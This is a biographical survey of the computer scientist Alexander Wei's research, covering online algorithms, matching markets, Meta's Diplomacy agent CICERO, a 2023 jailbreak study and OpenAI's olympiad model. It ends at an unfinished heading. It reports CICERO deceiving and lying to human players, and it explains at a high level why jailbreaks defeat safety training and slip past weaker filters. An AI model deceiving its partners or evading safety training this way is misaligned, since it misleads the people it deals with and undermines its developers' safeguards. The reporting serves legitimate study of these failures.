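# Alexander Wei: from learning theory at Berkeley to reasoning models at OpenAI

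## Harvard and Berkeley to 2022: algorithms, markets and learning theory

Alexander Wei is a computer scientist best known for leading the small OpenAI team whose experimental model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. He finished two degrees at Harvard in 2020 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. While at Berkeley, he worked at Meta AI on CICERO, a system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and co-wrote an early study of why language models answer harmful requests despite being trained to refuse them. He then joined OpenAI to work on reasoning models.

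A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training on an enormous body of writing adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word or fragment more probable. To write, the model picks a word or fragment, adds it to the passage and repeats. After this initial training, developers train the network further to follow instructions.

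Reinforcement learning trains a system to favour actions that earn higher rewards, instead of training it to imitate text. For a language model, an "action" can be a whole solution to a mathematics problem. The model writes many attempts, a checker marks those with the right answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A reasoning model is an LLM trained this way to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI (2025) described its own as "trained to think for longer before responding". The simplest form of reinforcement learning is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. Wei's work on markets, described below, concerns an elaborate version of this problem.

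Wei took an AB in computer science and mathematics and an SM in computer science at Harvard. In the biography he gave Facebook Research, which made him a fellow in 2022, he names Nika Haghtalab, Michael I. Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt as his Berkeley advisers. Short accounts of his career often leave Jordan out, perhaps because the title page of his dissertation, *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments* (2023), lists Haghtalab and Steinhardt as co-chairs of the committee, and Jordan and Song Mei as members.

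The same biography mentions two awards. One is third place in a prize for young researchers who study auctions and market design. INFORMS's *Michael H. Rothkopf Junior Researcher Paper Prize* page confirms the 2021 award for "Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms", which Wei wrote with Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Vahideh Manshadi. The other is a best student paper award from SODA, a leading conference on algorithms. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists only one SODA paper of his, from 2019, which he wrote alone at Harvard. That paper, *Optimal Las Vegas Approximate Near Neighbors in ℓp* (Wei, 2018), presents a way to search a large database that never misses a near match and is essentially as fast as the best methods that sometimes do. This matters when a miss could have serious consequences, as in a fingerprint lookup.

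Most of Wei's Berkeley papers concern how to make decisions using learned information that may be wrong, because the forecast is bad or the people supplying the data have reasons to mislead. The aim is usually to prove how much such errors can worsen the outcome.

### Acting on a forecast that may be wrong

An online algorithm must make decisions before it has seen all of its input. Theorists measure its performance by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect foresight, in the worst case over all possible inputs. The textbook example is ski rental. A skier who does not know how long the season will last can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100. With foresight, the skier would buy at once if the season were going to last more than 100 days and rent otherwise. Without foresight, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day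 100. The worst case is a season that ends on day 100, when the skier has spent $199 instead of $100, a ratio of about 2.

Suppose the skier now has a forecast of unknown quality from a machine-learning model. Following it blindly is dangerous. If it predicts a short season, the skier never buys, and in a season of 1,000 days pays ten times as much as necessary. That ratio grows without limit as the season lengthens. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) gave a rule that limits how much the skier relies on the forecast. The skier picks a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with a smaller λ meaning more trust. If the forecast is for at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ; if it is for fewer, the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy.

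With λ = 0.5 those days are 50 and 200. If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 against an ideal 100. If it correctly predicts a short season, the skier only rents, which is ideal. A wrong forecast of a long season is worst when the season stops on day 50, because the skier has paid 149 instead of 50. A wrong forecast of a short season is worst when the season reaches day 200, because the skier has paid 299 instead of 100. Both ratios are almost exactly 3. An algorithm's *consistency* is its competitive ratio when the forecast is perfect, and its *robustness* is its competitive ratio however bad the forecast is. This rule has consistency $1+\lambda$ and robustness $1+1/\lambda$.

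| λ | Buy on day (long season forecast) | Buy on day (short season forecast) | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that no rule can achieve 1.1 in one column of the table and 3 in the other. For rules without randomness the argument is short, and it also appears in two earlier papers. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 days. A skier whose rule guarantees a ratio of 1.5 when the forecast is right must buy by day 51, because buying later would push the total above 150. If the season then ends on the day the skier buys, the skier has paid 150 when 51 would have been enough. The guarantee for good forecasts therefore forces a ratio of at least 2.94 under bad ones, and this bound tends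 to 3 as the price of skis rises relative to the rent.

The new part was the randomized case, where the skier draws the purchase day by lottery and cares about the expected cost. Wei and Zhang wrote the lottery as a list of unknown probabilities, one for each day, and noticed that both requirements are linear in those unknowns. Whether a lottery with given consistency and robustness exists then becomes a question about whether a linear program has any solution, and they managed to solve the program by hand. With robustness γ, the consistency can be no better than

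$$\gamma \ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\right).$$

At γ = 3 this is about 1.22, so a lottery does a good deal better than the 1.5 of the fixed rule, but that is the floor. The lottery that Kumar and colleagues had designed essentially reaches it when skis are expensive. (They had slightly overstated its robustness in 2018. The correction shrinks to nothing as the price grows, so the match survives.)

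Wei and Zhang also studied scheduling, where a processor must finish several jobs of unknown length while keeping the sum of their finishing times small. For two jobs, they found the whole trade-off curve and an algorithm that attains it. The sum this algorithm achieves is never more than twice the ideal, even when it relies completely on its forecasts, whereas the earlier algorithm had no such limit in that case. For more than two jobs, their lower bound is exact only at the two ends of the curve.

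The severity of the trade-off depends on the problem. In ski rental, a rule that is perfect under perfect forecasts has no robustness. The trade-off is much milder in caching, the problem of choosing which items to keep in a small, fast memory. Wei wrote his own paper on caching in 2020. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) presents an algorithm with perfect consistency whose robustness is within an additive constant of the best possible.

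Consistency and robustness also describe only the extremes, and most forecasts are a little wrong. In ski rental, the fixed rule's guarantee worsens only in proportion to the error. With λ = 0.5 and an ideal cost of 100, a forecast that is off by ten days raises the ceiling from 1.5 to 1.7. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) discusses a finding that for some other problems every algorithm on the optimal curve is brittle, so a designer who wants performance to decline gradually has to give up some of the optimality that results like Wei and Zhang's describe.

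### Learning who should be matched with whom

A platform such as Lyft or TaskRabbit pairs customers with providers and sets what customers pay providers. The arrangement is a *stable matching* if nobody would rather be unmatched and no customer and provider could both do better by making a private deal. If the arrangement is unstable, some people have a reason to leave for a competitor.

*Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a market of three people. Charlene values a service at 9 from Percy and 12 from Quinn, but providing it costs Percy 5 and Quinn 10. Charlene and Percy would together gain 4, while Charlene and Quinn would gain only 2, so a stable matching has to pair her with Percy, at a price between 5 and 7. Percy would refuse a price below 5, and at a price above 7 Charlene would keep less than 2,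 so Quinn could offer her a better deal.

All of that assumes the platform knows the numbers, but real platforms do not. They cannot ask each user to rate every possible partner, and users may not know how they would rate them. A freelancer, for example, learns which projects suit them by doing some. The platform gets noisy ratings and usage data, and only for the pairs it has matched. It will make unstable matches while it learns, so it needs a measure of how bad they are.

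The paper uses a measure called Subset Instability, the largest amount by which any group of participants could do better on its own. The more obvious measure is lost value, the gap between the best total gain and the one achieved, but it is unsuitable here because it ignores prices. If the platform pairs Charlene with Percy at a price of 9, no value is lost, yet she gains nothing and has good reason to turn to Quinn. If the platform instead overrates Quinn and pairs Charlene with Quinn at a price of 11, she gains 1 and Percy gains 0. Charlene and Percy could have had 4 together, so the instability is 3, while the lost value is only 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that Subset Instability always equals the smallest subsidy that would make everyone content to stay. In this example, the platform could pay Charlene 2 and Percy 1. Added up over time, the instability is what it would cost the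 platform to keep its users while it learns about them.

The algorithm uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle for bandit problems. For each possible pairing, the platform keeps a range of plausible values that narrows as feedback arrives. In every round it assumes each value is at the top of its range and computes the matching and prices that would be stable under that assumption. The central lemma is that the resulting instability is at most the combined width of the ranges for the chosen pairs. A round can therefore be highly unstable only when the platform knew little about the pairs it chose, and it then gets feedback on those same pairs.

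This gives a bound on regret, which here means the total instability over $T$ rounds. With $N$ people on the platform and at most $n$ present in a round, expected regret grows no faster than $N\sqrt{nT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average instability per round falls towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples. No algorithm can do much better in general, and if everyone is present in every round, doubling the market doubles the number of rounds needed to reach a given instability per person. If people instead fall into a fixed number of types, and everyone of a type has the same tastes, regret depends on $N$ only through a logarithm. A bigger market then becomes easier to learn per person, because each match gives the platform information about everyone of the types matched.

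The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2023. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the setting to markets in which two matched people then play a game where one's gain is the other's loss.

### Strategic agents and oversized models

Jagadeesan and colleagues assumed that users report honestly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), by Haghtalab, Lykouris, Wei and colleagues, dropped a similar assumption for games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, as when a seller posts a price and a regular customer decides how much to buy. A customer who thinks ahead may refuse a fair price today so that the seller's algorithm treats it as too high. The paper's remedy is to delay the algorithm's use of each response. If the delay is $D$ rounds, and the follower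 values each later round at a fraction γ of the one before, then the follower gains at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ by misleading the algorithm. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05, where the most a follower can earn in a round is 1. The leader still has to tolerate small deviations of that size and act on old information, so much of the paper is about delaying no more than necessary.

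Modern neural networks have far more parameters than training examples, and classical statistics suggests that they should therefore do badly on new data. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) looked for a theory that could predict the error on new data from the training data alone. They tested candidates on a simplified stand-in, a linear model built on features from image-recognition networks. The stand-in was somewhat less accurate than the network. On one set of images in 100 classes, it got 19.0% of test images wrong, against 15.9% for the network after further training on the task. Bounds based on the size of the fitted coefficients failed, in some cases rising with more data while the true error fell. A correction to the training error that statisticians had proposed in the 1970s did work. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt proved conditions under which it must work, using random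 matrix theory, which describes the regularities of large arrays of random numbers.

That line of research makes up the second part of *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments*. The first part, on strategic and adversarial environments, includes the matching-market paper and the 2023 study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

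## Diplomacy at Meta AI and the failures of safety training, 2022 to 2023

Much of Wei's theoretical work concerned people who have reasons to mislead an algorithm. In 2022 he helped build CICERO, a system that negotiates with such people in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe just before the First World War. CICERO bargains with the other players by typing messages in ordinary English. Meta (2022) announced it on 22 November.

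*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper on the system by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, lists Wei under both Meta AI and Berkeley, without a job title. Its contribution statement names him among the 19 of 26 authors who developed the algorithms, code and experiments, and among the 15 who wrote the text. He is not marked as an equal contributor. The statement does not divide the technical work further, so it is unclear which components he worked on. The Meta fellowship he held that year was a grant for PhD students, not a job.

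### A game of unenforceable promises

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy controls a European power on a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. All players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can move into an occupied region only if it has more support than the defender, and neither unit moves if their support is equal. Support can come from other players' units, so a player without allies makes little progress.

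Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs about anything they like. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that nothing they agree is binding. Each player therefore has to allow for lies and honest changes of plan.

Programs had mastered chess and Go largely by playing against themselves. In a finite game between two players where one's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold when cooperation matters, because copies of a program can settle on habits that work well among themselves but make no sense to a human ally. Members of the team had already seen this in Diplomacy without conversation, where a self-play method that was superhuman in the two-player version did poorly in games with several people.

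Imitating human players has a different weakness. In an example from Meta, an opponent writes that they are glad CICERO has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In past games, players sent messages like that only after a real agreement, so a program that merely imitates those games might leave Paris even if it had agreed to nothing and leaving was a blunder.

### Planner, dialogue model and filters

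CICERO's planner combines the two approaches. An imitation model, trained on human games, reads the board and the conversation and estimates how likely a person in each position would be to make each move. A second model, trained by self-play, estimates how good the resulting position would be. The planning algorithm, called piKL, assumes that each player wants a high value but stays fairly close to human habit. It predicts that a player will choose move $a$ with probability

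$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the move's probability under the imitation model and $Q(a)$ is its expected value. The number λ sets the pull of human habit. (It has nothing to do with the λ of the ski-rental rule.)

Suppose a player has two moves. People choose the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, but the first has value 0 and the second has value 1. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the second move has a probability of about 0.40. At λ = 0.25, its weight rises to 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9 and its probability to about 0.93. As λ becomes very large, its probability approaches 0.2, the rate at which people choose it.

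The value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so the planner works by repetition. It starts from a guess about what every player will do, applies the rule to each player, averages the result with its earlier guesses and repeats. Wu, Lerer and colleagues had refined this method by letting λ vary, for an agent that plays without conversation. Wei did not co-write that work.

For CICERO's own move, the planner picks the one with the highest value of $Q(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)$, with λ at only 0.003, rather than drawing at random from these probabilities. In the example above, CICERO would choose the popular move only if its value were less than about 0.004 below the other's. Human habit and the conversation therefore strongly shape CICERO's predictions of other players' moves but barely restrain its own choice.

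The messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small even for 2022, which the team trained further on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages. To make its messages match the planner's moves, the team needed training examples that paired each message with the moves it was about. They could not use the moves players actually made, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds after writing. The team therefore trained another model on exchanges that looked truthful and used it to infer which moves each message implied. The dialogue model learned to write messages that fit a given set of moves, which the planner supplied during play. Diplomacy experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, against 76% for a version that was given only the conversation.

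Several filters then check each candidate message. A set of 16 classifiers detects nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that do not fit the planned moves. A third estimates how the other players would react and removes messages that would hurt CICERO's position, such as one revealing to a neighbour that CICERO plans to attack them.

### The 40-game test

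From 19 August to 13 October 2022, the team entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. CICERO sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 people. The organizers did not tell these players that one of their opponents was a program until the research was over. The team expected players who knew to look for the program and treat it differently.

When a game ended without an outright winner, players shared the score in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%, but CICERO averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, came second among the 19 who played at least five, and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. No one sent a message during play suggesting that they had recognized it as a program, although one player voiced a suspicion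 afterwards.

The conversation may have contributed less to these results than the team hoped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of CICERO play 180 games among themselves and allowed only three of the seven copies in each game to send messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful kind of message gained 0.2 more than random messages, which is well within the margin of error. Messages may affect copies of a program less than they affect people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with human players. CICERO won 20 of them, compared with the 14 or so expected by chance, given that it held 99 of the 168 seats. When CICERO proposed a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the proposal came from another person.

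### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue so that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their reason was that when CICERO discussed its own move for the current turn, the dialogue model worked from the move the planner had selected at that point. The filters could keep CICERO silent about an attack, but the design did not call for false statements. One developer went further and said CICERO would "never intentionally backstab".

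Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception because CICERO had planned the attack before making the promise, so a change of mind could not explain it. They also found that CICERO broke agreements and once lied outright, telling another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend when a technical failure had stopped it for ten minutes.

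Under their behavioural definition, a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than truth, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. When Agence France-Presse asked Meta about the examples, the company did not contest them and described CICERO as "purely a research project", according to the report in the Taipei Times (2024).

CICERO's design helps explain how its messages could mislead despite the team's precautions. Its messages were tied to its plans only for the current turn and only at the moment of writing. The planner recalculated after every message, and a promise affected the new plan only through the imitation model, which had almost no weight in CICERO's choice of its own move. Plans for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who break promises themselves. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted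 the plan caught only 65% of them. One would expect such a system to break promises. The North Sea exchange is harder to reconcile with "largely honest", but Park and colleagues picked it out by hand and gave no figure for how often such exchanges occurred.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to supply one by comparing the moves that players announced with the moves they made. They detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real and the method could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. Yet the human players, who knew that programs were taking part, marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, against 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges, however, and correctly spotted only five lies by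 other people.

On this evidence, CICERO probably broke its promises less often than its opponents did, though that is a low standard in Diplomacy. The claim that it would never backstab was wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, still uses the plot against England as an example of AI deception.

### Two diagnoses of failed safety training

Wei's next major paper dealt with another gap between what developers train a system to do and what it does. People had been sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT since its release in late 2022, and developers had updated their models in response. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why safety training failed and proposed two causes.

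The first is *competing objectives*. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing text that the model's earlier training makes very improbable. The safety objective sometimes fails to outweigh the others in these cases.

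Wei and colleagues traced this conflict to the training objective. They used the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose methods GPT-4 built on. Its training rewarded answers that people preferred but penalized the model for moving too far from its original predictions. CICERO's planner uses the same kind of penalty to balance a move's value against human habit. In an idealized version of InstructGPT's training, the trained model follows the same formula as the planner, with the original model in place of the human imitator and the reward in place of the move's value.

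Suppose the reward for refusing multiplies the odds of a refusal by 150. If the original model would refuse a certain request one time in five, the trained model refuses it about 97% of the time. In a context where the original model would refuse the request only once in 10,000 times, the same reward raises the rate to just 1.5%. Actual training is messier, and developers can increase the reward, but a model that stays close to its original predictions also keeps their weaknesses.

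The second cause is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from a very large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much smaller range of situations, so it acquires abilities that the safety training did not address. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model may interpret it correctly and answer as though it had never been trained to refuse. Competing objectives, by contrast, can defeat safety training even in familiar situations.

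To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests based on ones from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and 317 more that GPT-4 generated. They did not look at the larger set until they had collected the data. They used the models as ordinary chat users would, without access to their inner workings, and labelled the answers by hand. For both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, at least one of the jailbreaks they tried succeeded on every request in the smaller set and on at least 96% of those in the larger one.

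This measure counts a request as answered if any of several attempts worked, so it is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve but of little use for judging a casual user's chances of success. Answers only had to be on topic to count. Wei and colleagues did not score their accuracy, though they noted that many looked informative. They shared their findings with both companies before publication and left the strongest prompts out of the paper.

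The evidence for the diagnoses is less direct than the evidence that the models were vulnerable. When Wei and colleagues removed the ingredient they considered important, some jailbreaks largely stopped working, as their explanation predicted. But neither company had published its model's weights or full training data, so the researchers could not check what the safety training had covered or observe the objectives competing inside the network. They acknowledged this and called for similar studies on open models.

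### Why scale would not be enough

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scale alone would not eliminate jailbreaks, despite the hope that larger models would better understand their developers' intentions. If two training objectives conflict, training a larger network on them still requires a trade-off. They suggested that a full solution might require building human values into the first stage of training, instead of adding them at the end.

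Wei and his co-authors thought that scale could make mismatched generalization worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4, resisted certain jailbreaks only because it could not understand them, while GPT-4 understood and answered them. Safety training has to cover each new ability and the ways abilities can combine. Some simpler jailbreaks, however, worked much better on the smaller model. Their claim was also about scale alone, so it leaves open the possibility that developers could close the gap by extending safety training as fast as abilities grow.

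Fixing known jailbreaks one by one also had limits. Claude v1.3 refused every jailbreak from one popular family, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless request in the same style, and it remained open to other kinds of jailbreak. The fix had made it avoid a style of request without making it generally better at recognizing harm.

Wei and colleagues drew from this the principle of *safety-capability parity*, which holds that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Many developers use a filter to check a model's inputs and outputs. If the filter is a weaker model, it can miss a harmful exchange that depends on an ability it lacks. Human reviewers without help may miss such exchanges too. Attackers can also use a capable model to look for weaknesses, as Wei and colleagues did to automate part of their own work.

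Parity addresses the second diagnosis better than the first. A filter as capable as the main model can recognize whatever the main model recognizes, and because it only judges, it doesn't have to follow the user's instructions. That removes one source of conflict but leaves the main model's objectives unchanged. Running a second model of similar size on every exchange could also roughly double the computation. Wei and his colleagues presented parity as probably necessary, but did not promise that it would be sufficient.

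The success rates are for models released in March and April 2023, which their developers have since replaced several times. The diagnoses concern a training method, so they apply to later models only to the extent that developers still use it. In 2024 Wei co-wrote a paper on a related risk, that customers could undo a model's safety training if its developer allowed them to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

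## Joining OpenAI and the olympiad gold, 2024 to 2025

Late in his PhD, Wei also tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models in the jailbreak study, could solve harder problems if it spent more computation on each answer. In OpenAI's 2026 podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, he recalled getting no interesting results. But a team at OpenAI "seemed to be doing something pretty similar", and he joined it.

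He gave no exact date. He finished the PhD in 2023 and placed his first excitement about reasoning at "end of 2023, start of 2024", so he probably joined around then. He was certainly there in time to work on o1, the company's first reasoning model, which came out in 2024. The OpenAI credits for o1 name him as one of 47 core contributors to the reasoning research. (Jason Wei, one of the 21 "foundational contributors" above them, is someone else.)

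### Rewarding the right answer

Before it answers, o1 writes out its reasoning in a long chain of thought. In the simplest version of the training, the whole attempt, including the reasoning, is rewarded if the final answer is right, so nobody has to grade the individual steps. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as looking for errors, splitting a problem into parts and abandoning an approach that has failed. OpenAI found that o1 improved with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

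The method depends on a quick and reliable check. Every answer on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the checker only compares two numbers. A proof in prose can't be checked this way, and an expert may need hours to grade one.

Even a good automatic grader may not be enough to train a model to write correct proofs. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and the grader approves all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it approves 10 correct ones and about 50 wrong ones. Most of the reward then goes to proofs that only look right, and the model gets better at writing those.

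### A contest strategy that o3 made unnecessary

Programming contests suit reinforcement learning because a judge can run each program on test cases. In 2024 OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and entered the resulting model, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students. OpenAI's paper on this work, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), credits Wei and seven others with the "test-time strategy", the procedure for choosing which of the model's programs to submit.

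IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn points separately, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and a set of random test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every input, since these were probably versions of the same solution. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the programs' results on tests, then submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask. Each submission from a group lowered that group's score, so the system moved on to other groups if a highly ranked group's programs kept failing.

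This earned 213 points out of 600, which put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Submitting fifty programs chosen at random would have earned an average of 156 points. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal line. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the procedure did not select enough of them.

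OpenAI later gave the same problems to a version of o3, its next reasoning model, which scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit. OpenAI now used a very simple selection rule, submitting the 50 programs out of 1,024 per problem that had taken the most computation to write. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking a program, which was to write a second one that was slow but easy to get right and compare their outputs on small cases. This did part of the job of the procedure Wei's group had built by hand.

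Simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website, gave a similar ranking.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
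| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The ratings work much like those in chess, and a lead of 510 points means finishing ahead about 95% of the time. The table also shows that 285 of the 407 points the hand-built strategy added came from its crudest part, throwing out programs that failed the public tests.

OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the hand-built strategy. On Codeforces, o3 still used a learned scoring function to choose among its attempts. The paper does show that a contest-specific procedure can lose its value when the next general model arrives. Wei's team took that view of the mathematics olympiad.

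### An idea for proofs

Wei worked in an OpenAI group called MathGen. Around the start of 2025, he began developing a way to apply reinforcement learning to hard-to-verify tasks, such as writing proofs. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a July 2025 interview, his colleague Noam Brown recalled "a decent amount of skepticism" about the idea, although people agreed that Wei should be free to pursue it. Support grew as the model improved on hard-to-verify tasks. About two months before the olympiad, another researcher told Brown there was "really no chance" of gold and gave odds of two to one against. He then declined to bet because he thought it would be bad for morale.

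Wei had hoped to reach gold level by April but did not have a really good model until June. The core team for the final push of about two months was Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Brown, who had also worked on CICERO. Brown said the work was "mostly Alex", who had been developing the technique for some time before the other two joined. The three relied on OpenAI's existing models and infrastructure, and on the teams that ran them.

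Towards the end they greatly increased the test-time compute, letting the model work for hours instead of minutes. The team also had several agents work on a problem in parallel. Hsu told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), that gold first seemed possible to her after one long evaluation, when Wei had graded the results himself. Brown pointed out that long runs slow research, because if a model thinks for a month, each test of it takes a month too.

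The team could have avoided the grading problem by using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They chose ordinary prose because, as Wei put it, informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than anyone can formalize. He treated proofs as a convenient example of a much wider class of tasks. Proofs written this way are hard to grade automatically, but experts usually agree on whether one is correct, and they agree less often about the quality of a poem.

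Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Brown as saying that this "isn't an IMO-specific model". That describes the techniques better than the training data, because Brown also said that work in the preceding months had included collecting high-quality mathematical data and training on it.

### Five problems out of six

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each, three on each of two days. OpenAI gave its model the official problem statements after the contestants had finished, and allowed it the same two 4.5-hour sessions. The model had no internet access or other tools and had to write its proofs in prose. The first night's run began at about one in the morning. Brown went to bed, while Wei stayed up, apart from a nap, reading the model's partial work and checking its proofs by hand. The model often wrote "good" when a solution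 was coming together and "seems hard" when it was not.

OpenAI hired former IMO medallists to grade the proofs. Three of them marked each proof and had to agree on the score. The model got full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. According to Engadget, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, and 26 of them scored higher than the model.

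The proofs are correct but unpleasant to read, because they are written in clipped notes that include the model's reassurances to itself. Wei called the style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT tidy them up, but published the originals for transparency.

On problem six, the model used a great deal of computation and then returned "no answer". It lost few points by doing so, since a wrong solution to an olympiad problem seldom earns more than a point or so. The response matters more outside a contest. Mathematicians had complained to Brown that when earlier reasoning models could not solve a problem, they produced convincing wrong proofs whose errors took a long time to find. Wei said that the model's ability to recognize when it had no solution was one of the first signs that the research was working. One unanswered problem is weak evidence of that ability, however,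 and Brown claimed only that the model reported failure more often than its predecessors.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI has not explained the technique behind the result. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team would probably not be able to go into much detail. Hsu mentioned "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", which suggests that a model did some of the grading during training, but she did not describe how the grading worked or how the team kept it from rewarding plausible mistakes. They also did not say how much computation the model used, how many agents ran in parallel or how the system chose which proof to submit.

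In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl noted that AI systems often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution, which would raise human scores as well. Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal, declined to comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, said the organization could not validate the AI systems' methods, the computation they used or whether people had been involved.

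The objection applies less to the proofs. OpenAI chose the graders, but the proofs are public, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found no logical gaps in them. The only evidence for the conditions of the test is still OpenAI's own account. Google DeepMind solved the same five problems for the same score and had the IMO's coordinators grade its work. It also disclosed somewhat more about its method, including that it had given its model general hints on olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions to earlier mathematics problems.

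The two companies also disagreed about when they could announce their results. OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July 2025, after the closing ceremony, and Google on the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the IMO board's request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been recognized. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's timing, reported that the organizers and the companies working with them had agreed on 16 July to announce nothing until 28 July. Google later received permission to announce earlier.

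Brown said that OpenAI spoke to one member of the IMO board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that OpenAI did so. He also said that the IMO had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, which it declined, and had never offered one in prose. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was not part of the official assessment and so was not at the meeting on 16 July. It seems to have kept the one promise it made. But it could have learned of the wider request by asking the organizers about official grading, which would also have answered much of the criticism of its result.

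### How hard the problems were

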